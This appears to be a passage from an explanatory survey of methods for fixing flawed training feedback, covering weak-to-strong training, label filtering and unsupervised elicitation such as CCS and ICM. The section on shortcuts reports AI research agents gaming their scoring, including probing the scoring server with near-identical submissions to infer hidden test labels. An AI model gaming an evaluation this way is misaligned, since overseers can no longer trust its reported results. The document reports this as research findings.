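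All ten selected methods also lowered the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, but their test could miss a drop of about 11 points. In another search, which targeted ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable method closed 16.7% of the gap for sycophancy. A rejected method closed 64.5%, but it also made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

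The searches on the small models used public benchmarks for scoring, so they had a form of clean feedback throughout. The agents never saw the test questions, but they used the scores to decide which methods to keep and improve. The choice of benchmarks also affected what they found. When Chen and colleagues scored one search on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document hijack the model, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse.

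Another experiment replaced the benchmarks with an automated audit, in which one model writes difficult conversations and another grades the responses. Claude Sonnet 5 used these grades to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best set of roughly 2,400 training examples had raised the early version's audit score to 65%, while the released model scored 72%. The audit removes the need for a benchmark, but the method depends on the auditor detecting the fault.

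## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong training, unlike most of the methods so far, doesn't need someone to describe the fault or a test that detects it. A developer trains a capable model, the student, on labels from a less capable supervisor, and relies on what the student has already learned to correct their errors. In experiments the supervisor is usually a small model, which stands in for people rating work they can't fully judge. The student often ends up more accurate than the supervisor, but the size of the improvement depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels.

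### The experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of experiment, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels and measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the larger model's improvement over the small model as a fraction of the improvement it achieves when trained on correct labels.

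| Task | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

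Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every case. Results were weakest on predicting preferences, the task most relevant to flawed ratings because developers use it to train reward models. Fine-tuning the student first on the text of the responses, without the preference labels, raised the PGR on this task by 0.1 to 0.2.

The researchers used an old image classifier to supervise two vision models pretrained without class labels, to test whether the gains depended on similar tasks appearing in pretraining. The two models still closed 42% and 58% of the gap.

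When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once, because it learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes afterwards. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.05 to the PGR on preferences and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long, based on error bounds, and recommends an accurate, well-calibrated supervisor.

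### Letting the student disagree

Comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's helps show whether the student copies the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 15%. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels.

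To reduce the copying, the researchers added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer. For a yes-or-no question, let w be the supervisor's probability of "yes", f the student's, and f̂ the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂),

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a mismatch between a prediction and its target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

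The student is in effect trained towards (1 − α)w + αf̂, a mixture of the supervisor's label w and the student's own answer f̂, converted to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which is converted to 0. Ordinary training would pull the student up towards 0.7. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so the student keeps its answer of "no" and becomes slightly surer of it.

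With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it worked slightly worse than ordinary training. It also uses some outside knowledge, because the researchers balanced the datasets beforehand and set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes". That is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

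The confidence term helps if the student's initial predictions are better than the supervisor's. If those predictions already match false beliefs, the term would make the student more confident in these errors.

Fine-tuning a strong model on a weaker model's labels may improve how it represents the task internally, even if it also learns to copy the weaker model's mistakes. On a subset of the language tasks, linear classifiers trained with correct labels on the strong model's activations were 72% accurate before this fine-tuning and 78% accurate after it. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

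### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues also made artificial labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. First they trained linear supervisors on only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce every mistake. The student then improved very little on its labels. When the researchers flipped correct labels at random instead, the student became much more accurate than the labels. When they added random flips to reproducible mistakes, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it was roughly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

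The pattern of wrong labels also mattered in full fine-tuning on language tasks. When the labels on the longest prompts were the wrong ones, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned a small model's natural mistakes.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer as an opinion and asked what the model thought. The student could match every label by repeating that opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Raters who side with the user create nearly the same situation, because the user's opinion is in the prompt and predicts their rating. Weak-to-strong training therefore has the least effect on the kind of error that produces sycophancy.

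### What the student can and cannot represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the improvement with a theorem about predicting numbers:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

Each error is an average squared distance from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the labels it trained on. The theorem assumes that training finds the best fit to the labels within a convex set of functions (one that contains every weighted average of its members), and that this set contains the truth. The set of all linear functions of a fixed internal representation is convex.

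The proof is geometric. The supervisor's labels are a point that may lie outside the set, and the truth is a point inside it. Training moves the student to the point in the set nearest the labels. From there, the directions to the labels and to the truth are at least 90 degrees apart. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the labels to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

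For example, suppose correct answers deserve a score of 1 and wrong ones −1. A supervisor adds half a point when an answer agrees with the user and subtracts half a point when it doesn't. It also adds or subtracts another half point according to an intricate pattern. If correctness, agreement and the pattern are unrelated and each is equally often positive and negative, the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

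| What the student can represent | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correctness and agreement | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correctness, agreement and the pattern | 0 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the student halves the error by discarding the intricate pattern, but it learns all of the bias towards agreement. Any capable language model can represent whether an answer agrees with the user, so such a model can't be in the top row. The bottom row seems to imply that more capable students copy more, but Burns and colleagues observed the opposite. Real training is short, though, and a small model's mistakes may be hard for a larger one to fit in that time.

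Charikar and colleagues extend the result, with extra error terms, to limited data and to students that can only approximate the truth. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) proves a similar relation for classification, using KL divergence to measure misfit.

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to the value of its labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses students that learn linearly from several supervisors. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the resulting students have errors of 3 and 6. The student's error depends on whether the supervisors' largest mistake lies in a direction that the student can represent.

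They also prove that unlabelled data is not always enough to determine which supervisor to trust. They construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisor labels and students. Training on the same supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. The error can rise because the student can't fully represent the truth in this example. The best weights for the two supervisors also swap, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8. Correct labels resolve the ambiguity, and the number needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation.

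### Supervisors that know some groups better than others

A supervisor may also be less reliable on cases that were rare in its training data. For example, if a classifier was trained to tell cows from camels using images that showed nearly all the cows in pastures and nearly all the camels in deserts, it will be more likely to misclassify a cow on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) ask whether a student can still outperform such a supervisor in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*

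Their answer depends on the share of unusual cases in two datasets: ℓ in the labelled data that trained the supervisor, and u in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student. Suppose that the student has plenty of data, that the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, and that half of the test cases are unusual. The errors are then proportional to

- supervisor: k + (½ − ℓ)² D
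- student: 1 + (u − ℓ)² D

where k is at least 2 and reflects how complicated the supervisor's representation is, and D measures how far apart it places usual and unusual cases. With k = 3, D = 50 and ℓ = 0.4, the supervisor's error is 3.5. A student whose data has the same mix (u = 0.4) has an error of 1. If only a tenth of its data is unusual, the error is 5.5, which is worse than the supervisor's, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

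The supervisor's labels are most reliable near the mix of cases it trained on, and the student learns an average of those labels over the mix it sees. So if the supervisor trained on unbalanced data, balancing the student's data can shrink the student's advantage over the supervisor. Liu and colleagues observed this on four image datasets, using supervisor-student pairs from five pretrained vision models.

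To address this, they retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with the label less. This improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with average relative gains of 4% to 12% per dataset. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on their tasks without success, but they didn't combine it with selecting confident examples.

These supervisors were trained on labels that were correct apart from random noise, and they made mistakes because they had too few examples of some groups. But raters who prefer agreement may have seen thousands of false beliefs and still reward agreeing with them, so matching the mix of cases wouldn't remove their bias.

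### Asking the strong model to rewrite the labels

A developer can train the strong model on the weak labels directly, or first show it the labels and have it write better ones, which is called label refinement. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, neither approach produces the intended behaviour when the weak labels are biased, however much data there is.

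One approach treats a model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as personas. Training should change how often the model uses each persona, but not what each persona knows. Suppose a strong model answers half the time as a candid adviser and half the time as a flatterer, and the developer wants only the adviser. A weaker model provides examples of candid advice, but it makes factual mistakes and is a little too eager to please.

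Training on the examples teaches the strong model the mistakes and the eagerness along with the candour. Refinement avoids the factual mistakes, because the strong model writes its own answers after reading the examples. But it first has to infer which persona the examples call for. If it settles on the adviser with probability 80%, a fifth of the refined answers still come from the flatterer. In general, the distribution of refined answers is

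Σₖ p(y | x, k) · q̂(k | x),

where p(y | x, k) is how persona k answers prompt x, and q̂(k | x) is the probability that the strong model infers persona k. The answers are right only if q̂ matches the intended proportions. Collecting more refined answers gives a better estimate of the wrong mixture.

Somerstep and colleagues then describe an idealized procedure that would succeed. It separates the strong model's personas and matches each persona in the weak data to the nearest of them. It takes only the persona proportions from the weak data and uses the strong model's own answers. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model, they approximated this procedure by sorting the model's answers into clusters and fine-tuning it on the cluster closest to the weak examples. Direct training reduced accuracy, and refinement transferred the intended persona only partly. The cluster method transferred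 the persona without reducing accuracy.

The procedure works only if each persona in the weak data lies closer to its counterpart in the strong model than to any other. If the weak examples were so flattering that they resembled the flatterer more than the adviser, the procedure would select the flatterer. The researchers also doubt that it is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where a model's answers don't fall into a few clean groups.

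### Deciding which labels to believe

A developer can also discard the labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues found that filtering by the supervisor's confidence helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a small neural network that uses the supervisor's internal activations at the last word of its answer to predict whether the label is correct. They then train the student on the labels with the highest predicted chance of being correct.

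The small network learns from questions with known answers, but these can come from a different dataset in the same format. For general knowledge, it trained on MMLU and then filtered labels for five other multiple-choice tests. The table gives the accuracy of several students. "Random" means the same number of weak labels, chosen without filtering.

| Task and models | Supervisor | Untrained student | Random | Trusted | Correct labels |
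|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The first row also shows that a PGR can be misleading. The untrained student already outperforms its supervisor, so it would have a PGR of 0.78 without learning anything from the labels. Training on random weak labels would raise this to 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring progress from the untrained student's score. On that scale, random labels recovered 87% of the benefit of correct ones, and trusted labels recovered 101%. A simpler filter, which kept the labels the supervisor was most confident in after reading five worked examples, recovered 93%.

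In the Qwen chess test, trusted labels gave better results than correct ones, mainly because the filter chose better puzzles. Replacing the supervisor's moves with the official solutions on the same puzzles left accuracy at 43.6%. Also, some of the supervisor's supposed mistakes were strong moves that the dataset didn't list. Using each student to supervise the next larger one raised the final score to 48.2%. OLMo's results were much weaker, 13 points below those with correct labels.

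A small set of correct labels from the target task can also show how strict the filter should be. Suppose 400 labels with known answers pass a given threshold and 3% of them are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, adds

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n) = √(ln 20 / 800) ≈ 6 points

at 95% confidence, so at most about 9% of all the labels that pass should be wrong.

The filter works less well when the task format changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Bias would cause a similar difficulty. A filter trained on questions without user opinions has had no examples of mistakes caused by an opinion, so it may accept labels that favour agreeing with the user. The method also needs the supervisor's activations, which developers can't read from human raters.

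### Nine Claude agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. The study used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Half of the test data came from datasets that were not used for training.

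Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting labels from the strong model, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours that cost about $18,000. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. They chose their own experiments and shared code and findings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and progressed more slowly, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human result.

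The comparison doesn't measure equal effort, since the agents worked many more hours and the two people were tuning existing methods. It does show that much better methods existed for this pair of models. Wen and colleagues describe five of them:

| Method | How it treats the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolutionary search | Gives more weight to labels that match a direction in the student's activations found without labels, then adjusts the student to answer consistently | 0.93 |
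| EM posterior | Estimates where the labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps labels that fit the student's own representation of the examples | 0.75 |
| Curriculum | Trains on confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens labels that the student has trouble learning | 0.62 |

Several of these rules would be risky with biased ratings. Overlap density keeps a label if similar examples have the same label, which removes scattered errors. But if raters consistently preferred agreement, similar examples would share the same error, and the rule would keep them. Epiplexity likewise favors labels that are easy to learn, including those that follow a simple bias.

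### Estimating where the labels go wrong

The EM posterior method comes closest to the corrections for known error rates described earlier, but it estimates the rates itself and lets them vary between examples. For each pair of responses, A and B, it works as follows:

1. It asks the untrained strong model which response is better, using several wordings and both orders, such as three wordings in two orders. Each of the six answers gives a margin, the log-probability of A minus that of B. Together the margins give a starting estimate π of the probability that A is better.
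2. It records four features of the pair: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the two models agree.
3. It fits a model of the supervisor's errors. This has two rates, each a logistic function of the features: t, the probability that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and s, the probability that it picks A when B is better. The method chooses the parameters that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable, allowing for both possible truths in each pair. It needs no correct labels.
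4. It combines the two opinions by Bayes' rule. If the supervisor picked A, the probability that A is better becomes

πt / [πt + (1 − π)s].

5. It sharpens the confident results, softens the uncertain ones, and trains the student on them as probabilities.
6. It adds the trained student's predictions to the evidence, fits the error model again and recalculates the labels. It goes through this training and recalculation twice. The final student then answers by itself.

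Suppose the strong model gives A a 30% chance of being better than B, but the supervisor picks A. If the supervisor is reliable on such pairs, picking A 90% of the time when A is better (t = 0.9) and 20% of the time when B is better (s = 0.2), the probability that A is better rises to 66% and the label stays A. If the supervisor is unreliable, with t = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the probability rises only to 34%, so the corrected label favours B.

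This method uses the strong model's predictions in place of clean feedback. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it fails when the judgments it compares share a bias. If the supervisor and the strong model both rate flattering answers too highly, the method counts their agreement as evidence that the supervisor is reliable.

### Transfer to other tasks

The researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on judging maths solutions and code, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the result worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

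Wen and colleagues also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The score improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They found that the untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it to answer with only A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first would give a stronger signal. So far, the method has succeeded only on small models.

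### Shortcuts, and who held the answers

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student choose it without using the supervisor's labels.
- On code, agents wrote and ran tests on the solutions to find out which ones worked. They also sorted solutions by which model had probably written them, since some models were right more often.
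- Some trained with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and built the next round on it.
- Some worked out test labels from the scoring server. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and saw which version scored higher. They did this for the five examples on which they were least certain.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught using them, and chose the chat task for the main search because it offered fewer shortcuts. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours.

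The tricks were possible because every submission was scored against true labels. The agents' workspaces contained no true labels, and the methods were meant to train only on weak ones. But the agents could request a PGR as often as they liked, and they used it to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The figure of 0.97 therefore shows how well weak labels can work when clean feedback guides the choice of method. The true labels on the chat task were also preference labels, so any bias in them counted as correct.

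A developer without true labels couldn't run this search and would have trouble using its results. One of the two best methods on chat and maths made the student worse on code, and detecting this required true labels for code.

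## Replacing ratings with the model's own judgements

A developer may not need weak labels if a strong pretrained model already represents the right answers and only has to learn which task the developer wants done. Unsupervised elicitation discards the ratings and takes labels from what the pretrained model represents. These labels can't copy a rater's mistakes directly, although the model may have learned the same mistakes from its pretraining text.

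The methods in this section search for a set of answers that fit together. Asking the model directly is often not enough, because it may imitate people's misconceptions and the question alone may not make the task clear.

### A direction that behaves like truth

An early method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a year before Burns led the first weak-to-strong experiments. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method has four steps:

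1. The developer writes out each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two statements is true.
2. The developer records the model's activations at the end of each statement. From each one they subtract the average activation for all statements with the same answer word. Otherwise the clearest difference between the two would be the word "Yes" or "No".
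3. A small linear classifier learns to turn these activations into a probability that the statement is true. The language model itself doesn't change.
4. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement, the answer is yes when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above one half.

The classifier trains without labels, on the loss

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

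The first term measures consistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence, and is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. With only the first term, a classifier could reach zero loss by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, and with only the second, by giving every statement 0. With both terms, these classifiers have losses of 0.25 and 1, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01.

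Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so a classifier that gets every answer backwards fits as well as one that gets every answer right. Agreement between raters had the same ambiguity, since it couldn't distinguish three good raters from three who were usually wrong. In their tests, Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever direction was more accurate, which uses a little information from the correct labels. They suggest that conjunctions could determine the correct direction without labels, since "A and B" is true less often than A alone.

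Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate and a classifier trained on correct labels was 83.7% accurate, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap. CCS had a larger advantage when wrongly answered questions came before the real one, which lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9% while CCS stayed above 82%. The model seemed to contain information that its answers didn't reflect. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers.

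The two statements differ in more than truth. If the prompt mentions a user's opinion, the user would also agree with exactly one of them, and that feature satisfies the loss as well as truth does.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement, that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score

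U = α · P − I.

P is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each example, the developer puts all the other examples and their labels into the prompt and reads off the probability that the pretrained model gives to that example's label. The developer then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of contradictions between pairs of labels, with each pair counted once in each order. The rules for contradictions are simple. For example, two solutions to a maths problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". The weight α starts at 50.

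Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about which behaviour is more harmless. The table adds invented probabilities for two ways of labelling the claims.

| Claim | First labelling | Second labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False (0.9) | False (0.6) |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True (0.9) | True (0.6) |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False (0.9) | True (0.3) |
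| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True (0.9) | False (0.3) |
| P (sum of logarithms) | −0.42 | −3.43 |
| I (contradictions) | 0 | 0 |
| U with α = 50 | −21 | −171 |

Neither labelling contradicts itself, so logical consistency isn't enough to choose between them. The first is chosen because its labels all follow from one idea of harmlessness, while in the second, honesty is labelled as good in one case and cheating as good in the other.

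Reversing every label in the first labelling produces one that prefers lying and hacking. It also follows a single idea, but it scores lower because it conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". If each of its labels had a probability of 0.7, its U would be −71. The wording of the task therefore favours one of the two opposite labellings, whereas CCS has no way to choose between them.

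Calling all four claims true is a more serious rival. Language models tend to repeat labels they see in the prompt, so each "True" might have a probability of 0.95. P would then be −0.21, and even with both contradictions counted, U would be −14, higher than for the sensible labelling. At α = 50 the penalty is too small to rule this out, so the search also repairs contradictions as they arise:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
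2. It picks another example, usually one with a logical link to those already labelled. It can also return to an earlier example and change its label.
3. It chooses the label that the model finds most probable given the other labelled examples.
4. If two labels contradict each other, it tries every consistent pair of labels for those examples and adopts the best if that raises the score.
5. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T falls as the search goes on.

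The last step, borrowed from a method called simulated annealing, helps the search escape a poor early set of labels. T starts at 10, so the search at first accepts a 5-point drop about 61% of the time. After 2,560 steps, it accepts a drop of that size only about 1% of the time. When the search ends, the developer fine-tunes the model on the labels or puts them into its prompt as worked examples.

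### How the labels compare with human ones

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks: judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging claims about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on new examples.

| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Human or correct labels |
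|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Author's gender | not tested | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) |

ICM scored within about a point of correct labels on three tasks and did better than human labels on Alpaca. Five people hired to guess writers' gender were right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model. This task stands in for those where a model is much more capable than its supervisors.

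On Alpaca, each human label in the training data came from one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four. So ICM was better than a single person at predicting what most people would choose. But if the voters shared a preference for agreeable responses, that preference would count as correct in this test.

ICM's wrong labels did less harm than random errors. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random to match ICM's accuracy. Models given these labels as examples performed worse than models given ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are mostly ones the model would have made anyway, so a developer can't expect ICM to correct them.

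### How much depends on the search

Much simpler methods come close to these results. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, had the untrained model label some examples, put those into the prompt to label more, and repeated this while enforcing the consistency rules. Using the resulting labels as examples in the prompt closed 83% to 100% of the gap between the untrained model and one given correct labels. A version of the method that used fine-tuning closed 91% to 99%. Prompting with randomly labelled examples still closed 53% to 93%, probably because the examples showed the model the format and the kind of question.

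So these benchmarks mostly test whether a method can make the task clear to the model, which isn't difficult. ICM's advantage over the untrained models may also have looked larger than it was, because the original prompts ended with a stray space that probably lowered the untrained models' scores. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the untrained model, against about 65% in the original study. The model is still far better than people at this task, but ICM may have added only a few points.

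The TruthfulQA result also relies on some clean feedback, because the consistency rule was derived from the correct labels. The rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were true or both were false. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so they must share a label. If a model confidently labels London false, the rule leads it to label the other three false as well, even if it has no information about them.

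Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM, even after confirming their settings with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and then fell to 60%. A developer with no correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the search. ICM is also slow, because checking each new label means recalculating the probabilities of all the existing ones. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end GPUs, while the simpler method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

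Matching correct labels also depends on having little data. The original experiments used 2,000 to 2,600 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly ten more points, while the simple label-free methods mostly didn't improve and sometimes fell to near chance. ICM has not been tested at that size. Large sets of correct labels probably teach the model something new, which a method that draws only on the model's existing knowledge cannot do.

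### An assistant trained without human ratings

For a more realistic test, Wen and colleagues trained two assistants from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. One learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels, and the other from a reward model trained on ICM's labels.

Production data is too long to fit into one prompt, so a version of ICM uses fine-tuning instead. It divides the examples into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to relabel the part left out. Where labels contradict each other, it resolves the conflict in favor of the label the model is most confident in. After relabeling every part, it repeats the process with the new labels.

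The two assistants performed equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were especially good. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

Another of Anthropic's production reward models, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants. The comparison therefore shows that ICM can replace human labels without lowering the score from a company's existing reward model. It doesn't show whether either assistant was less sycophantic than the other, since that reward model may overrate agreeable answers.

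Discarding ratings makes most sense when good ones are scarce, because results for the reward models themselves depended on how many human labels were available. On RewardBench, Claude 4 Sonnet did 6% better when trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM than when trained on 512 human labels. With 5,000 human labels, the human-supervised version was better on average. The difference was clearest on two hard sets of questions, where the human-supervised version was right 66% of the time and most of the other reward models were close to guessing.

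### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that methods like ICM do have supervision, but that it comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the pretrained model:

log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

This is close to ICM's mutual predictability, except that each answer depends only on the earlier ones. In one of their examples, a model is asked which sauce goes on burgers and which on fries. It assigns a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both and 17.5% to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. If each question is considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the combination of mustard on burgers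 and ketchup on fries has a probability of only 17.5%, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

A set of answers is coherent if the pretrained model can describe it briefly. Qiu and colleagues prove that preferring short descriptions limits overfitting when a developer has a few correct labels. They also prove that this guarantee is strongest when the model is closest to the process that produces the right answers. The guarantee concerns the worst case, and they caution that it doesn't show coherence works better than other methods in practice. Their explanation of why coherence works with no correct labels depends on a conjecture.

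Their experiments also show that a developer can pursue coherence too far. They repeatedly had a 1-billion-parameter model revise its answers to maths problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to an average peak of 45.9%, then ended at 35.6% after 40 rounds.

The choice of model may also matter. Among larger models, coherence was a better guide to answer quality when measured by a purely pretrained model than by one trained on human preferences. That would be a reason to elicit labels before ratings have influenced the model. However, the evidence is limited because quality was measured by each model's standing on LMArena, which depends on public votes.

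One objection is that a set of false beliefs can also be coherent, as conspiracy theories often are. Qiu and colleagues reply that most such sets conflict with what the model learned in pretraining and so score poorly, but they leave open whether this is enough to identify the truth. Their reply is weakest for popular misconceptions, which the pretraining text supports.

### What people still supply

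Label-free methods still depend on human choices. People write the task description, such as "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?" A researcher who replicated ICM reported in the comments on the forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that these key words and the consistency rules seemed to matter more than mutual predictability. People also choose the inputs, which determine what the labels can be about. If the more accurate response in every pair were also the longer one, labels based on length would be just as consistent as labels based on accuracy. Finally, people write the consistency rules, which can carry correct answers into the labels, as happened with TruthfulQA.

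*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, acknowledges that ICM gives developers only limited control over how the model behaves, so people still have to provide a task description or a constitution. It suggests using ICM to label which of two responses better follows a written principle. Someone would then need to check that the model interprets the principle as intended.

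The researchers also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned it. They asked ICM only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the pretrained model's concept of a good poem does not include mentioning the sun.

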